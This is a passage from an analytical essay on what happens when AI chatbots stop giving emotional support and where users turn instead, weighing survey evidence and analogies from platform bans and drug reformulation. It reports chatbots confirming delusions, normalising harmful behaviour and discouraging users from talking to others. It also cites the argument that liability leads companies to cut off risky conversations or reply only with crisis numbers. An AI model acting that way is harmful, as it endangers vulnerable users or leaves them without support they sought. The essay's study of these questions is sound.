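Some people rebuilt their companions without leaving ChatGPT. In the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined, members shared instructions for recreating a companion in GPT-5, such as by setting up a customised version of ChatGPT with the right style. Others tried and failed, and one member was grieving because the companions were "nothing like themselves".

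Other users moved their companions to other services. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote one whose companion had started in ChatGPT and now ran in Kindroid, a rival app, and another who had partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, the researcher Jaime Banks gathered responses from 58 of its users, who often tried to recreate their companions on another platform, according to Do and colleagues.

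These accounts show that some people switch, but not how many. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to search five Reddit communities and found 86,551 posts that might be about losing or leaving a companion. That number is probably too high, because they judged only 10% of a random sample to be on the subject, which would imply about 31,000. It also includes posts by people who chose to delete the app. The researchers read about 800 posts closely to find the different ways people make sense of a loss, not to measure the share who switched.

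None of these studies measures how many Replika users left for other apps, how many teenagers returned to Character.AI through adult accounts, or how many people replaced GPT-4o with an open model. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or compare rival services' usage before and after each withdrawal. A usage comparison would miss anyone who runs an open model on a computer at home, because no company has a record of those conversations.

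## Where people go when a source is closed

Whether chatbots should stop giving emotional support depends largely on where people would go instead. Stopping may protect people if most of them would talk to a friend, but it may hurt them if most would find a worse chatbot.

### The harm-reduction argument and its opponents

Harm reduction means making a risky practice safer for people who will continue it, instead of trying only to stop it. Needle exchanges for drug users are a familiar example. Applied to chatbots, the argument against withdrawal has three premises:

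1. People in distress will look for support whether or not the chatbot gives it.
2. Many of them can't reach anything better.
3. The sources they can reach are worse than the chatbot.

Laura Vowels, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton, makes roughly this argument in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, an October 2025 BMJ news analysis by Stokel-Walker. She compares stopping people from using chatbots for support to the prohibition of alcohol. Like other critics of such bans, she expects companies to relabel their products as "wellness", with no therapist or psychiatrist overseeing them. She also points to British waiting lists, saying that two years is a long time for a 12-year-old to wait.

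Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at companies' incentives. It cites an article by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, and argues that a company liable for any conversation later linked to harm will end conversations that carry that risk or answer every hint of distress with a crisis number. It says people will then take those conversations somewhere with less oversight, as Miers and Yeh say happened when social media companies restricted talk of suicide. Techdirt gives no figures for how many people moved.

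Many clinicians favour restriction because they think chatbots can draw people away from other help. A chatbot is free, available at midnight and already open on the phone, so people may confide in it when they would otherwise have told a sister or booked an appointment. Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab argue that a chatbot's empathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying real help, and that ending replies with a question prolongs the conversation. They want companies to fix mental health support for teenagers or disable it.

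In March 2026, three Irish bodies representing 14,300 mental health professionals went further and demanded an immediate ban on AI "therapy". In IACP's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026), they warn that chatbots may confirm a user's delusions, have no duty to alert anyone to danger, and can deepen dependence and harm real relationships. Therapists have a professional interest in keeping therapy human, but they also treat some of the people harmed by chatbots. Their demand concerns AI "therapy", not every conversation about a bad week.

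Both sides could be right about different people. A lonely man with no family may have nobody else to talk to, while a student with a good counsellor may be using a chatbot to avoid her.

### A sum over destinations

The disagreement can be written as a sum. For each place that users might go, take the share who go there and multiply it by the difference between the harm there and the harm with the chatbot. Then add the results:

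change in harm per user = Σ (share going to a destination) × (harm there − harm with the chatbot)

Withdrawal helps if it reduces total harm across users. Harm has to include the harm that support would have prevented; otherwise, having nobody to talk to would count as harmless. Anyone who gets around the block contributes zero to the change in total harm, because nothing has changed for them.

The numbers in the table below are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 users come to serious harm each year while using the chatbot.

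| Destination | Share of users | Harm per 1,000 users a year | Difference from the chatbot | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 10% | 4 | −6 | −0.6 |
| Friends or family | 30% | 7 | −3 | −0.9 |
| Nobody | 30% | 12 | +2 | +0.6 |
| A less careful chatbot | 30% | 16 | +6 | +1.8 |
| Total | 100% | | | +0.9 |

Withdrawal would therefore cause 0.9 extra cases of serious harm per 1,000 users a year. The 40% who move to a better source gain 3.75 on average, and the 60% who move to a worse one lose 4. If those averages stay the same, withdrawal stops helping when the share moving to worse sources reaches:

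3.75 ÷ (3.75 + 4) = 48%

The answer is sensitive to the harm assigned to having nobody. The clinicians might put that figure at 8 instead of 12, because a person without a chatbot sleeps on the problem or eventually sees a doctor. The total then becomes −0.3, so withdrawal helps. "Nobody" now counts as better than the chatbot, which leaves only one worse source. The threshold for that source falls to 33%, just above the 30% who go there.

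The sum also leaves out two groups, each of which would need its own row. If easy access creates use, a withdrawal protects future users who would never have gone looking for support. Other people lose help with related requests because of false positives.

### What users would do instead

Most users say they have an alternative. Verasight's September 2025 survey, *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, asked 353 people who had used AI for emotional support whether they would have someone to talk to without it. About 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a professional, and 17.5% said they had no one. These answers count against the second premise for most users, but 17.5% of a very large group is still many people.

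Many users are also already in treatment. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of Belgian users, 42% were seeing a therapist and another 40% had seen one before. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. Of these, 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

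But people who have someone to talk to aren't always willing to do so. The most common reason Varadarajan and colleagues' participants gave for choosing AI was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person. Closing the chatbot would not change that feeling. This reason applied to 62% of participants, while 40% said they had nobody they trusted and 31% said they couldn't afford professional help. One participant feared telling a professional because nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's, if she were admitted to hospital.

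Others can't get care because it is too expensive or there isn't enough of it. One participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, used AI because it was free but would have preferred "an actual therapist in all cases". Only about half of people in England with common mental health problems receive treatment, mostly medication, according to Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026).

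People in a crisis have even fewer options. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 Americans who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. About a third of the users could not reach a professional or a friend at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. A third of the users feared being judged. One user's only support was her boyfriend, and her problem was with him.

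Afterwards, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. The chatbot may have led these people to other help instead of delaying it, although the survey can't show what they would have done without it. The survey also recruited through a mental health charity, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation, so it may have missed people whom a chatbot had failed to help.

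None of the 53 said they had contacted a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. A lab that replaced support with a crisis number should not assume that many people would call it. Suggesting that people contact a friend may work better. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional help had no detectable link with contacting a professional. These are correlations, and people with good friends may get the suggestion to contact them more often.

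There is some evidence that chatbots replace professional care. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 in October 2025. Among the 511 who used AI for mental health and had ever seen a professional, 28% said they now went less often, 57% about as often and 14% more often. Half of the 83 heavy users said they went less often.

The pattern reverses among people currently in counselling, of whom 26% went more often and 16% less often. Most of the decline came from people who had already stopped treatment. They might have stopped because they had a chatbot, or turned to the chatbot because they had recovered or run out of money. A KFF poll (2026) has a similar gap. It found that 42% of Americans who had used AI for mental health advice followed up with a professional, but it did not measure how many of the others would have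 seen one without AI.

### Where Ash's users went

Slingshot AI withdrew its support app, Ash, from the United Kingdom in January 2026 because it was unclear whether regulators would treat the app as a medical device. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) surveyed former users about what they had relied on most since the withdrawal.

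| Main source of support after Ash | Share of 384 people |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT | 27.1% |
| None | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16.4% |
| Private therapist | 8.1% |
| National Health Service | 4.9% |
| Anything else, including other wellbeing apps | 17.5% |

Only 13% relied mainly on a professional, so the withdrawal did not lead many people to therapy. Most of those who used general-purpose AI chose it because it was instant and cheap, and fewer than one in five said it was more helpful than the alternatives.

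Slingshot employed most of the authors and would benefit if regulators concluded that removing its app, Ash, was a mistake. Only 5.3% of the people invited responded, and they had used Ash far more than those who didn't respond. Of the respondents who had sought no support since the removal, 57% said the past month had been worse than usual, compared with 42% of all respondents. But the survey did not record how they had been before the removal, and some may have sought no support because they didn't need it.

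These are still the best shares available, and they can go into the sum with the invented harm figures. If "anything else" is as harmful as the original chatbot, the contributions are:

- professionals: 13.0% × −6 = −0.78
- friends and family: 16.4% × −3 = −0.49
- nobody: 26.0% × +2 = +0.52
- other chatbots: 27.1% × +6 = +1.63

The total is again about +0.9. But if the other chatbots are no worse than the one that closed, their contribution is zero and the total becomes −0.75, so withdrawal helps. With these figures, withdrawal stops helping once the other chatbots harm about 2.8 more people per 1,000 than the closed one did.

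The effect of withdrawing a use therefore depends on what a lab's competitors offer. If OpenAI alone withdrew emotional support, many people would probably move to Gemini or Claude, which may be about as safe. If every large lab withdrew it, those people would be left with companion apps and open models that nobody monitors. A law that made all the careful companies withdraw it could do more harm than one company withdrawing it alone.

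### Benefit and harm from chatbot support

Finding real numbers to replace the harm figures is much harder. Users mostly report benefits. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 92% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it helpful, though only 25% called it very helpful. Techdirt cites a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said the app had helped them avoid suicide.

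People in the same surveys also reported serious harms. In a British poll, two-thirds of chatbot users found chatbots beneficial, and 20% said one had helped them avoid a possible crisis, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. But Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that, in the same poll, 11% had received harmful information about suicide and 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Subtracting 9% from 20% doesn't give the net benefit, because an averted crisis and a triggered one may differ greatly in severity, and people can't know what would have happened otherwise.

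Averages also obscure the harm to people at most risk. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits, but those with such thoughts reported more harm and more reliance on AI. Over half of all participants had seen a chatbot normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had recently been psychiatric inpatients, 90% had. How often people used AI made no clear difference, so a limit on daily use might not protect them.

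Withdrawing a use could therefore help people at high risk and hurt everyone else, or do the reverse if those at high risk also have the worst alternatives. Assessments should estimate the net effect separately for each group.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that nobody has established a causal link between chatbot use and psychiatric deterioration. There is also little evidence that general-purpose chatbots have lasting benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which many participants described feeling better, but the trial tested Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, so its results may not apply to ChatGPT.

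A lab that had already decided to withdraw support could produce better evidence by withdrawing it from randomly chosen groups of users at different times and surveying everyone who agreed to take part. Comparing the groups that still had access with those that had lost it would show how people fare with and without the chatbot.

### Reddit's community bans

One of the clearest results from restrictions outside AI favours bans. In 2015 Reddit closed several communities for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and the racist r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to compare members of these two communities with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the communities they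 moved to did not become more hateful.

That study could not follow people who left Reddit. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) examined r/The_Donald and r/Incels, two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But the users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on the new site, so a smaller group may have become more extreme.

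The first premise of the harm-reduction argument was largely wrong here, because many people did not look hard for a replacement. People who mock strangers need an audience, which is hard to move. A lonely person can move much more easily because they need only one chatbot, and they are still lonely after losing the old one. The fall in newcomers is more relevant, because it supports the clinicians' view that easy access creates some of the use.

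### Instagram's limits on pro-eating-disorder tags

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for some tags that people used to promote eating disorders, and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had responded by misspelling the tags, turning "thighgap" into "thyghgapp", and the misspellings became more elaborate over time. Communities that used the variants showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts contained more about self-harm.

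The people most committed to an eating disorder may also have been the most willing to learn new spellings, so the block could have separated them from other users without making anyone worse. The researchers counted posts but did not measure illness, and they could not observe people who lost interest when the original tag stopped working.

This case resembles a chatbot block in two ways. Many of the users were unwell and looking for company, and the restriction relied on wording, which they could change. The cases differ in what users get after changing their wording. The Instagram users stayed on the platform and found each other again. Someone who disguised a request for comfort as a short story would also stay with the same chatbot, but might get less suitable help because the request would hide that the distress was real.

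### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid that people misused by crushing the pills for a faster high. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version much harder to crush. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36% to 13% in 21 months. Judged only by OxyContin use, the change was a success.

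However, many users moved to heroin. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the reformulation, and rose more where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that for each opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one more heroin death. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths rose more in states where more people had misused OxyContin beforehand.

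Heroin is so much more harmful than the drug it replaces that even a modest share of users switching to it can cancel the benefit to everyone else. Emotional support has no obvious equivalent to heroin. People who lose a chatbot companion may grieve, but they do not go through physical withdrawal, and a bad chatbot is much less likely than heroin to kill its user. The closest parallel is a small group of people in crisis who might move from a chatbot that recognises suicidal intent to one that encourages it.

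### Britain's age checks

Since July 25, 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required websites with pornography to check that visitors are adults, for example with a face scan or identity document. Services must also keep children away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that British visits to Pornhub, which had introduced checks, fell by 47% in about two weeks.

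Some of that fall came from people finding other ways to reach pornography. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that large pornography sites without checks had gained British visitors. Other people used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. According to Ofcom, the regulator, daily use of VPN apps roughly doubled to more than 1.4 million people, then fell to about 900,000 by November, still well above the level before the checks. The British figures don't count visits through a VPN, so the 47% fall overstates how many people stopped.

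None of these figures separates children from adults, though the policy was meant to protect children. The policy succeeds when a 12-year-old no longer stumbles on pornography, and an adult who uses a VPN to avoid a face scan is only a minor problem for it, but traffic data can't distinguish the two cases.

Of the four restrictions, this one most resembles withdrawing a chatbot in how easily people can switch. They can find another site within seconds, as they could another chatbot, and eight commenters in the Ash survey said they had used a VPN to keep the app. But someone with only a mild wish to visit a pornography site may give up at the first obstacle, while a person in distress may try harder or be too exhausted to try at all.
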